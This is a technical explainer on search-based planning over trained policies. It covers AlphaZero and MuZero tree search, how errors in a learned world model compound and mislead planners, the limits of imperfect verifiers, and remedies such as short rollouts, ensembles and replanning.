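# Search-based planning on top of trained policies where no simulator exists

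## How search improves a trained policy when the rules are known

In search-based planning, a program compares the predicted outcomes of several possible actions, or sequences of actions, before it carries one out. Chess programs have worked this way for decades. Between 2015 and 2017, the AI company DeepMind combined search with deep neural networks in a series of game-playing programs, including AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which beat top professional Go players and a world-champion chess program. These programs could all try out moves in an exact copy of the game. Robots and software agents that book travel through a web browser have no such copy of their surroundings. Whether search can help them as much depends on how much the exact copy contributed to the game-playing programs' strength, which researchers have measured fairly precisely in board games.

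A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In Go it consists of the stones on the board, whose turn it is, and some recent history, because the rules forbid repeating a position. An action is one of the choices open in that state. A policy is a trained network that maps the state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given state onward. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based Search*, give the formal version. The environment takes a state s and an action a and returns a reward R and a next state, possibly at random. The value of taking a in s, and following the policy π afterwards, is the expected sum of the rewards to come:

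q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Board games need neither discounting nor intermediate rewards, so the value is the expected final result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A simulator is an exact or near-exact copy of the environment that a program can set to any state and run forward without affecting the real environment. A program that applies the rules is enough for Go.

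### One move by AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for every move and one number, the value, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. The probabilities are a policy, since a program could play the most likely move. AlphaGo Zero instead uses them as a policy prior to guide a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations step by step and spends more trials on the branches that look best. Each move in the tree has a prior P from the network, a visit count N, and Q, the mean value of the positions that the search has reached through it.

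Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, describe the search as a loop of what they call simulations. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program picks the move with the highest score under the rule given below, applies it in the simulator, picks again from the resulting position, and goes on until it reaches a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree.
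2. Expansion. The program adds the leaf's legal moves to the tree, each with zero visits and with the network's probability as its prior.
3. Evaluation. The network's value for the leaf serves as the estimate of how the game would end from there. One call to the network supplies this number and the priors together.
4. Backup. The program goes back along the path to the root, adds one visit to every move on it, and averages the new value into each move's Q. A value that is good for one player counts as bad for the other, so its sign alternates along the path.

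A sequence of predicted steps like this is called a rollout. The earlier AlphaGo programs also continued rollouts to the end of the game with a separate, fast policy, whereas AlphaGo Zero stops at the leaf and uses the network's value estimate.

In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and the "temperature" τ controls the randomness of the choice. With τ = 1, the program plays moves in proportion to their visits. As τ approaches zero, the setting for serious games, it always plays the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than the mean value Q, because a high mean from only two visits may be due to chance. After the opponent replies, the program searches again from the new position, keeping the part of the tree that still applies.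 Executing one step, observing the result and searching again is called replanning.

### The selection rule

At every position in the tree, the program selects the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

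Take a position with three moves and ten visits so far, and set c to 1.25. This is the value that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. (Their rule adds a logarithmic term to c, but at ten visits it comes to less than 0.001.)

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus | Score |
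|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.296 | 0.396 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.395 | 0.995 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

The network gave the first move twice the prior probability of the second, so the search tried the first move in most of its early simulations. But the second move scored better, so the search chose it for the eleventh simulation.

Suppose the eleventh simulation reaches a lost position with value −1. The second move's mean drops from 0.6 to about 0.07 and its score to 0.378, while the first move now scores 0.411, so the twelfth simulation returns to the first move. If the second move's mean instead holds at 0.6, the next six simulations all go to it, and it overtakes the first by eight visits to seven. A search cut off after ten simulations would still have played the first move, because the prior determines where a search begins and it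 takes a fair number of simulations to override it.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The 2018 journal paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, shows snapshots of one AlphaZero search from a game against the chess program Stockfish, taken after 100 simulations and at intervals up to a million. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but ended up pushing one to d5.

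Averaging may also reduce the effect of errors in the neural network's value estimates. A classical chess search backs up the single best line for each side, which carries the largest errors to the root. In an earlier preprint on AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) suggest that errors tend to cancel when the search averages over a large subtree. They offer this as an explanation for AlphaZero's success but do not test it separately. It would also apply only to errors in different directions, because averaging does not remove an error shared by every position in the subtree.

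### Search results as training targets

So far the network has stayed fixed. AlphaGo Zero's network started from random weights and learned everything from games that the program played against itself, with a search before every move. For each position the program stored the search probabilities π (the visit counts turned into proportions) and, once the game was over, the result z. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities p and value v to reduce the loss

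(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The third is a standard penalty on large network weights θ. Its coefficient c is unrelated to the constant in the selection rule.

The policy is trained on the search probabilities because they contain information it lacked when it evaluated the position, which is the network's evaluations of later positions. Training it on its own output would teach it nothing, since the network already matches that target. In the example above, after sixteen simulations with visits of 7, 8 and 1, the targets are 0.44, 0.50 and 0.06 against priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training moves the network towards these targets, so next time it gives the second move a higher probability before any search. The next search starts from this better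 prior, goes further along good lines, and produces better targets again. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because its probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the raw network's.

According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy because visits concentrate on the moves with the highest Q, as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. In a board game, the final results correct errors in these estimates, because the rules determine who won regardless of what the network predicted. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the policy target is ready as soon as each search ends, while the value target has to wait for the end of the game. A 200-move game therefore yields 200 policy targets but only one result, which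 all its positions share.

Search thus has two uses, producing better training data and choosing better moves, and a system can use it for either one alone. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested the two uses separately in MuZero, which searches inside a learned model instead of the real rules. The eight tasks included video games, simulated robot control and Go on a small 9×9 board, and scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0% and the full system 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and never searched to choose a move, reached a median of 46.7%. Searching deeper only to compute the targets raised this to 68.5%, and searching only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. Search at evaluation, after training had ended, made a large difference only in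 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, which suggests that on most of the tasks the trained policy had already learned most of what search could add.

### Playing strength with and without search

The benefit of search at decision time is clearest in full-size Go. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which played its most likely move without search, in a tournament with the full system and older programs. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

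| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, full system | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |

The programs had five seconds per move. Search raised the same network's rating by 2,130 points, a gap at which the weaker side has practically no chance of winning. The network was strong even without lookahead. It was rated only 89 points below a program that searched on 176 graphics processors and had defeated the European champion.

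The raw network had trained for 40 days on the results of searches, so the 2,130 points measure only what search adds at decision time. A network that had never learned from search would presumably rate below 3,055, but the tournament did not include one. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues noted in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) that AlphaZero plays below top human level without MCTS, and that nobody had yet built a superhuman Go program without some form of MCTS.

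A few seconds of search can improve play substantially even after weeks of training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of AlphaZero-style programs for the board game Hex, found that computation during training and computation at decision time can replace each other according to a simple relationship. The paper's explanation is that training has to improve play across all positions that might arise, while search has to improve it only in the current one.

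The prior in turn reduces the amount of search needed. Silver and colleagues report that in the 2018 matches, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6, although it examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero probably managed this because its network steered the search away from most of the pointless moves.

### What the simulator supplies

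Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three places where AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game: to compute the position after a move, to list the available moves, and to recognise the end of a game and score it. Two more services are easy to overlook because they come free with a board game. The full list is:

- The next state. The simulator returns exactly the position that follows a move. Its fortieth step is as reliable as its first, so looking further ahead adds no error from the simulator.
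- A return to any earlier state. All 1,600 simulations begin from the same position, which is possible only because the program can restore it at will.
- The legal actions. AlphaZero's chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves, and the rules strike out the illegal ones. The search compares items on a finite list and knows that the list is complete.
- The final verdict. Even in Go this took some care. Human scoring conventions are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a variant, Tromp-Taylor scoring, that a program can apply to any final position.
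- Almost no cost and no risk. In chess, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds and played 44 million training games. Nothing happened to anyone when it lost.

The method as described needs all five. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that such planning did not carry over directly to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants because it depends on known rules or an accurate simulator.

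### Open-ended domains

An open-ended domain has no complete rulebook, no fixed list of actions and often no automatic score, and the agent can observe only part of it. In most such domains, trying an action is also costly and hard to undo. One example is an agent that has to move a traveller's flight from Tuesday to Thursday through a web browser.

The agent cannot compute the next state, because a click on "change flight" may bring up a fare difference, a sold-out notice or an expired session, depending on the airline's software and what other customers have just done. It also cannot see all of the current state, since the page does not show the number of seats left, the fare's small print or the traveller's other plans.

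Going back is unreliable too. The browser's back button can't restore a cancelled booking, and the old seat may be gone by the time the agent tries to rebook it. The possible actions are also endless, because the agent can type any text into any field, try another airline, write to customer service or ask the traveller a question. A search that compares a handful of these may never consider the right one.

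Booking a trip online also lacks the clear outcome of a Go game. A confirmation page shows that a booking exists, but not whether a cheap ticket with a six-hour layover was what the traveller wanted, and the traveller may find that out only at the airport. Each trial may also charge a credit card, and at five seconds per page, 1,600 trials would take more than two hours, compared with 0.4 seconds in Go.

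Search is harder when players cannot observe the full state, even if the rules are known. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so they have to plan for every state the game might be in. A program can simulate the game exactly, but Fickinger and colleagues still found deep tree search intractable. Looking one step ahead means comparing about 20 possibilities, while searching over all two-step joint policies of two players means comparing about 20²⁰.

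Few real settings lack everything on the list. A programming agent can restore its files from a saved version and run tests that partly check its work. A robot arm has a well-defined set of motor commands, but no exact prediction of what they will do to a cup. A language model can freely discard a paragraph of its own reasoning, but it may have no way to check whether the paragraph was right. When the next state is unavailable, the usual substitute is a world model, an approximate predictor of what follows an action, usually learned from data. The search can run on its predictions much as it runs on a simulator, except that Q then averages over states that might never occur.

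## How errors in a learned model mislead a search

Suppose a world model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, and forty with probability 0.95⁴⁰, about 13%. A search using this model, unlike one using an exact simulator, would mostly compare forty-step continuations that would never happen.

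Real errors are rarely independent. After one wrong prediction, the model continues from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes a second error more likely. But many errors do no harm, because wrong states mislead a search only to the extent that they distort the predicted values. For example, a model of a robot's camera view can get the colour of a wall wrong without changing which action is best.

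### From wrong states to wrong values

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, puts a limit on this distortion. Take a fixed policy and run it both in the real environment and in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model has them right. Let e be the largest total variation distance between the true and the predicted probabilities of the next state, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. The model's estimate of the policy's value is then off by at most

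γe / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, so it is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It enters the formula twice because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to go wrong and also puts more reward at stake after each error. For a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (e = 0.01), the limits are:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
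|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The last column comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% at every step without end, so that after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of the probability. They track the overlap between the real and the predicted distributions instead. After t steps the overlap is still at least (1 − e)ᵗ, which has the same form as the 0.95¹⁰ above, and adding up the steps gives a maximum error of

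1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this bound, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. In their example, the agent in the real environment stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but in the model it moves, with probability e per step, to a state that gives no reward and that it never leaves.

A planner picks the policy that looks best in the model rather than keeping one policy fixed. Lobel and Parr show that the loss, compared with the truly best policy, is at most twice the value error. For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this bound allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100, so a model that is 99% right at every step has almost no guarantee. Most models should do far better than this worst case, since their errors won't all fall on the states that matter most. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator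 Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from training the model on a different objective, because sharper analysis cannot remove the dependence on the horizon.

### Shorter horizons for less accurate models

A planner can also look less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the discount factor of the task, γ_task, from the discount factor γ that the planner uses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a model estimated from n observations of each action in each state, they prove that with high probability the loss is at most

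(γ_task − γ) / ((1 − γ_task)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² × √(C/2n)

C is a logarithm that grows with the number of states, actions and policies considered. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it vanishes as γ approaches γ_task. The second term is the loss from the model's inaccuracy. It rises steeply with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ is generally an intermediate value that increases as data grows.

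Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. With γ = 0 the planner always takes the largest immediate reward, so errors in the predicted next states cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies might be the best one, depending on those predictions. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be the best once γ is high enough, and a planner that chooses among them using little data will tend to fit noise in the data.

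The best planning discount averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 across 1,000 random problems of that size, with γ_task = 0.99 and models estimated from 5 to 50 short trajectories. Discounts in that range look two or three steps ahead, in a task where rewards count for about a hundred steps. The same pattern appeared in a tree search that had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of continuations, where the best search depth grew as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

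*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern beyond these small problems, in a neural network model of four simulated control tasks. The planner searched over short action sequences and replanned after every step, and only the length of the sequences varied. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the model's usual setting of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. Language models may have the same difficulty. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model's correctness fell steadily as the number of future actions it had to predict rose from one to three.

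The model with the best one-step predictions may not be the best one for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of a world model called LeWorldModel, compared three trained versions on a task of navigating between two rooms. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst of the three for long-horizon planning. The paper suggests that the more accurate model led the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how much history they used, and three versions are too few to separate the explanations.

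### Why a search favours overestimates

Suppose several actions are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search picks the action with the highest estimate, which is the one whose error is most favourable, so the chosen action's estimate is too high on average. The average excess is 1.16 with 5 candidates and 2.5 with 100. It keeps growing slowly with the number of candidates n, but never exceeds √(2 ln n).

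If the actions really are equally good, the search loses nothing except an accurate expectation. The loss comes when a dependable action competes with uncertain ones. Add an action that is worth 1 and that the model estimates exactly, and let all the other actions be worth 0, with the same noise as before:

| Uncertain actions | Average of their highest estimate | Chance that a worthless action wins |
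|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 97% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.9% |

A wider search makes the choice worse here, even though the model's errors are no larger than before. This is the simplest form of model exploitation, a search's tendency to select actions whose value the model overestimates. Practical planners are more exposed to it than you would expect from the table, because they repeatedly generate new candidates close to the ones with the best predictions instead of drawing candidates only once. This can lead them to concentrate on a region where the model is wrong.

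Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. They used latent world models, which predict a numerical summary of the next camera image rather than the image itself. A plan's score depends on how close its predicted end comes to the summary of a goal image. The planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best scores, samples new sequences that resemble those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, they executed the current plan in the simulated environment to see whether it worked.

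On Wall, a task of steering through a door between two rooms, the share of plans that succeeded fell from 56% after 11 rounds of planning to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. By round 30 the planner had found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner were tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems the planner had already solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

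Failing plans were hard to detect from the model's own output. Tian and colleagues tried to separate them from working plans by predicted cost, by how unusual the predicted states were, and by how extreme the actions were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, none of these measures scored above 0.63. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. It didn't change that share on Cube, a task of moving a block with a robot arm, because the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

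Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found that more search usually helped. On Push-T, a task of pushing a block into position, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search (5 rounds of 64 sequences) and in 67.4% with a large one (30 rounds of 300). This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, because Zhang and Li compared only these two budgets, and their small search stopped well before round 11, where success peaked on Wall in Tian and colleagues' study. Tian and colleagues also found tasks, including Push-T, on which longer search with one of the models lost no solved problem. So a longer search first finds better plans and may later abandon them for worse ones, and how soon that happens depends on the task and the model.

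Zhang and Li also executed the candidates the planner had not chosen. After a small search in PointMaze, a maze task, the final set of candidates contained a working plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored candidate worked in only 56.2%. After the large search, the top-scored candidate did no better than one picked at random from the final set (75.7% against 76.9%). The same score had already been used to select these candidates over many rounds, so the remaining differences between them were probably the ones it measured least accurately.

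Prediction errors are only part of the reason a search chooses bad plans. Zhang and Li ranked the plans again using the state each plan actually reached instead of the predicted one. This removed about 90% of the loss from choosing badly in PointMaze, but less than 10% on Push-T. On Push-T, the measure of distance to the goal was itself a poor guide, so even an exact simulator would hardly have improved the choice.

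### The ceiling from an imperfect verifier

Instead of predicting consequences, a system can generate proposals until one passes a check. A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed action or answer. Suppose that 30% of proposals are right, and that the verifier passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proposals that are right is then

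(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.285 / 0.355 ≈ 80%

A proposal passes about once in three draws. Drawing more proposals raises the chance that one passes, but an accepted proposal is still wrong one time in five, so the success rate has a ceiling of about 80%. Accepting every right proposal instead of 95% of them would raise the ceiling only to 81%. If the verifier passed 1% of wrong proposals instead of 10%, the ceiling would be almost 98%. The quality of the proposals matters just as much. If only 5% are right, the ceiling with the original verifier is 33%.

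The 80% also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that proposals are right 55% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, which still averages 30%. Among proposals that pass on the first draw, 80% are still right, but most of these proposals come from the easy tasks. If the system keeps drawing until it has an accepted answer for every task, its answers are right on 92% of the easy tasks and 33% of the hard ones, or 63% overall. The extra attempts go mainly to the hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

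Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They had language models write many solutions to short programming problems from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each collection's original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set of tests to check which accepted programs worked. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

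Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For several of them, even unlimited resampling against the original tests would not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct answer a benefit of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even if computation were free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model for the task at all.

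These models are from 2024 and the problems were short, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems, but the arithmetic does not depend on the model. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling does not apply to a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof. Such a checker can be run on any number of attempts, and if it rejects some valid proofs, more attempts usually make up for that. Even the human-written tests in this experiment were imperfect. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs, but Stroebl and colleagues did not examine them.

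### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to limit accumulating errors is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses a model to train a policy rather than to choose moves. MBPO starts each rollout from a state the agent has visited, predicts a few steps, and trains the policy on the result. Many short rollouts from different starting points can cover a long task without predicting far ahead in any one of them.

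On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of a standard model-free method after 3 million. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also found that the model tended to underestimate real returns, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting the model.

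Short rollouts miss whatever happens later. A planner can attach a value function to the last predicted state, as AlphaGo Zero does at the leaves of its tree, but the value function is also learned, and the search will favour states it overestimates. No single rollout length suits every state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a separate estimate of how much error accumulates from each state and uses it to set the horizon. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to the model's uncertainty.

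Uncertainty estimates can also counter the selection effect. A common approach trains several models on different resamplings of the same data, known as an ensemble, and treats their disagreement as a sign that data is scarce. MBPO draws each prediction from a randomly chosen member, so that a policy cannot profit for long from one member's mistake. A planner can go further and subtract a penalty:

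score = average estimate − β × disagreement

In the earlier example with 100 worthless actions, suppose the disagreement correctly reflects the noise and set β = 2. The best of the worthless actions then scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 on average, so the planner usually picks the dependable action, which scores 1. But an uncertain action that is really worth 2.5 also scores 0.5 on average, so the planner usually rejects it too. The penalty makes a planner avoid unfamiliar actions whether they are good or bad. Using an ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training.

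An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. Tian and colleagues traced the failing plans on Wall to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the camera images. Models trained on the same labels would probably all make the same mistake, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the prediction was reliable.

Tian and colleagues propose a different penalty that needs no ensemble. A small extra network infers which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised final success on Wall from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% of a model they had fine-tuned on corrected labels, and added 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time. The penalty cannot catch a plan whose actions fit the predicted states but would lead to different states in the real environment.

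Another way to limit exploitation is to keep the search close to the policy prior, since the trained policy mostly proposes actions that resemble those it learned from. AlphaZero's selection rule already does this. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the shares of visits that the search gives to each action approximate the probabilities y that maximise

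Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y departs from the prior P. The weight λ equals c√N / (A + N), where N is the number of simulations so far and A is the number of actions, so it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. In the three-move example of the previous section, λ falls from 0.30 after 10 simulations to 0.03 after 1,600. If the mean values stayed the same, this would raise the probability of the second move, which has a prior of 0.3, from 67% to 96%.

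Relying less on the prior as simulations accumulate makes sense with an exact simulator, because more simulations give better estimates. But extra simulations don't correct the errors in a learned model, and the search still relies less on the prior as they accumulate. A designer could hold λ, the weight on the prior, constant or cap the number of simulations. Either choice makes search less useful, because it would then seldom overrule a policy that has overlooked the best action.

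Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors because each new search starts from the real state, so the errors do not build up over the whole task. In Zhang and Li's experiments, replanning raised success in PointMaze from 61.8% to 89.6% with the small search and from 77.1% to 91.0% with the large one. On Push-T with the large search, it added less than one percentage point. But each new search uses the same flawed model, so an error that keeps favouring the same bad action can mislead the agent repeatedly. With replanning, Tian and colleagues' planner reached 70% success on Cube, and adding their consistency penalty still raised this to 81%.

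Replanning requires a full search at every step, and it helps only if the agent can recover from its last step. A robot that pushes a block slightly off course can correct the error with its next push, but the flight-booking agent cannot restore a cancelled booking by searching again.

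## MuZero: search inside a model learned from play

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, keeps AlphaZero's tree search but runs it inside a world model instead of a program that encodes the rules. The model learns from MuZero's own games and does not have to predict the next position or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the system on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari 2600 video games. Later studies examined how accurate the model is and how much of MuZero's strength comes from searching in it.

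### Three functions in place of the rules

The model consists of three neural networks:

- The representation function turns the agent's recent observations into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. Its input is the last eight board positions in Go, and the last 32 screen images and actions in Atari.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
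- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

The representation function runs once per search, to produce the root of the tree. From there, each simulation follows AlphaZero's selection rule down to a leaf, where the program calls the dynamics function and the prediction function once each. A search therefore takes about as much computation as AlphaZero's. The program can easily return to an earlier state because it stores every hidden state in the tree.

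MuZero uses the rules of the game only at the root of the search tree, where it removes moves that are illegal in the actual position. Deeper in the tree it relies on the policy, which soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so MuZero is trained to keep predicting the same final result however far the search goes.

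Training uses stretches of recorded play. Suppose one starts at move 40 of a Go game. The representation function encodes that position, and the dynamics function then receives the next five moves of the game, one at a time. This produces six hidden states, one encoded and five predicted. At each of them, the program compares the predicted reward r with the actual reward u, the value v with the outcome z, and the move probabilities p with the probabilities π that the search produced at that point in the game. The loss adds up the errors over all six states:

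Σₖ [ error(uₖ, rₖ) + error(zₖ, vₖ) + error(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0 to 5

In board games, the value target z is the final result, and the loss has no reward term. An Atari game can last half an hour, so z is instead the discounted sum of the next ten rewards and the search's value estimate for the state that follows them. Training adjusts the three networks jointly, so an error in the fifth prediction also changes how the representation function encodes the starting position.

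### Value equivalence

The model only has to be value equivalent, meaning that a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the environment. This loss doesn't compare a hidden state with the real next position, so a model of a racing game can leave out the clouds and represent the track in any form that leads to the right predictions.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, use a more exact definition that Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. Fix a policy, a value function v and a number of steps k. The model is value equivalent for them if

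E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ v(sₖ)]

has the same value in the model as in the environment, whatever the starting state. To guarantee that planning finds the best policy, this has to hold over an unlimited number of steps for every deterministic policy, including those the agent has never followed.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path gives a reward of 1 and the right path gives 0. A model that predicts 1 for left and 5 for right is value equivalent for a policy that always turns left, but a search in this model will choose right. In ordinary training, MuZero would soon correct this error, because the agent would turn right, receive nothing, and add that experience to its training data. An agent that learns only from stored games cannot correct the error this way.

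### Results in board games and Atari

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero when both ran 800 simulations per move, although MuZero's network was smaller. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi.

Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the Go programs up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds during training. MuZero still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. This is surprising because MuZero's model was trained only on five-step predictions, and large search trees go much deeper. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) measured average depths of about 15 steps with 400 simulations and 30 steps with more than 10,000, in smaller MuZero programs for 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row).

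Search added much less in Atari. Scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and fell a little in much longer searches. MuZero already did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy's own choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what the search could add.

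Search during training still made a large difference. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training targets with those of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from rewards and uses no search. With the same network size and amount of training, this version improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned an effective policy even with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

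Across the 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. The best earlier system, R2D2, which uses no model, had reached 1,921%. But MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 points and R2D2 scored 2,061. The first points in that game come only after a long series of correct moves, so a model that learns from rewards, values and search results probably had almost nothing to learn from.

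MuZero reached these scores after 20 billion frames of play per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. It finished in 12 hours because the games ran in an emulator on many machines at once. The self-play games in Go, chess and shogi also ran on a program that applied the rules and declared the winner. So MuZero searches without a simulator but still trains with one. A flight-booking agent that learned the same way would have to make and cancel an enormous number of real bookings and receive a score for each.

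### How accurate the model is

He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They ran the same action sequences in the model and in the real environment and compared the total rewards. When the actions came from the agents' own behaviour, the model's errors were close to zero over a few steps but grew steadily with the horizon, which went up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered their data.

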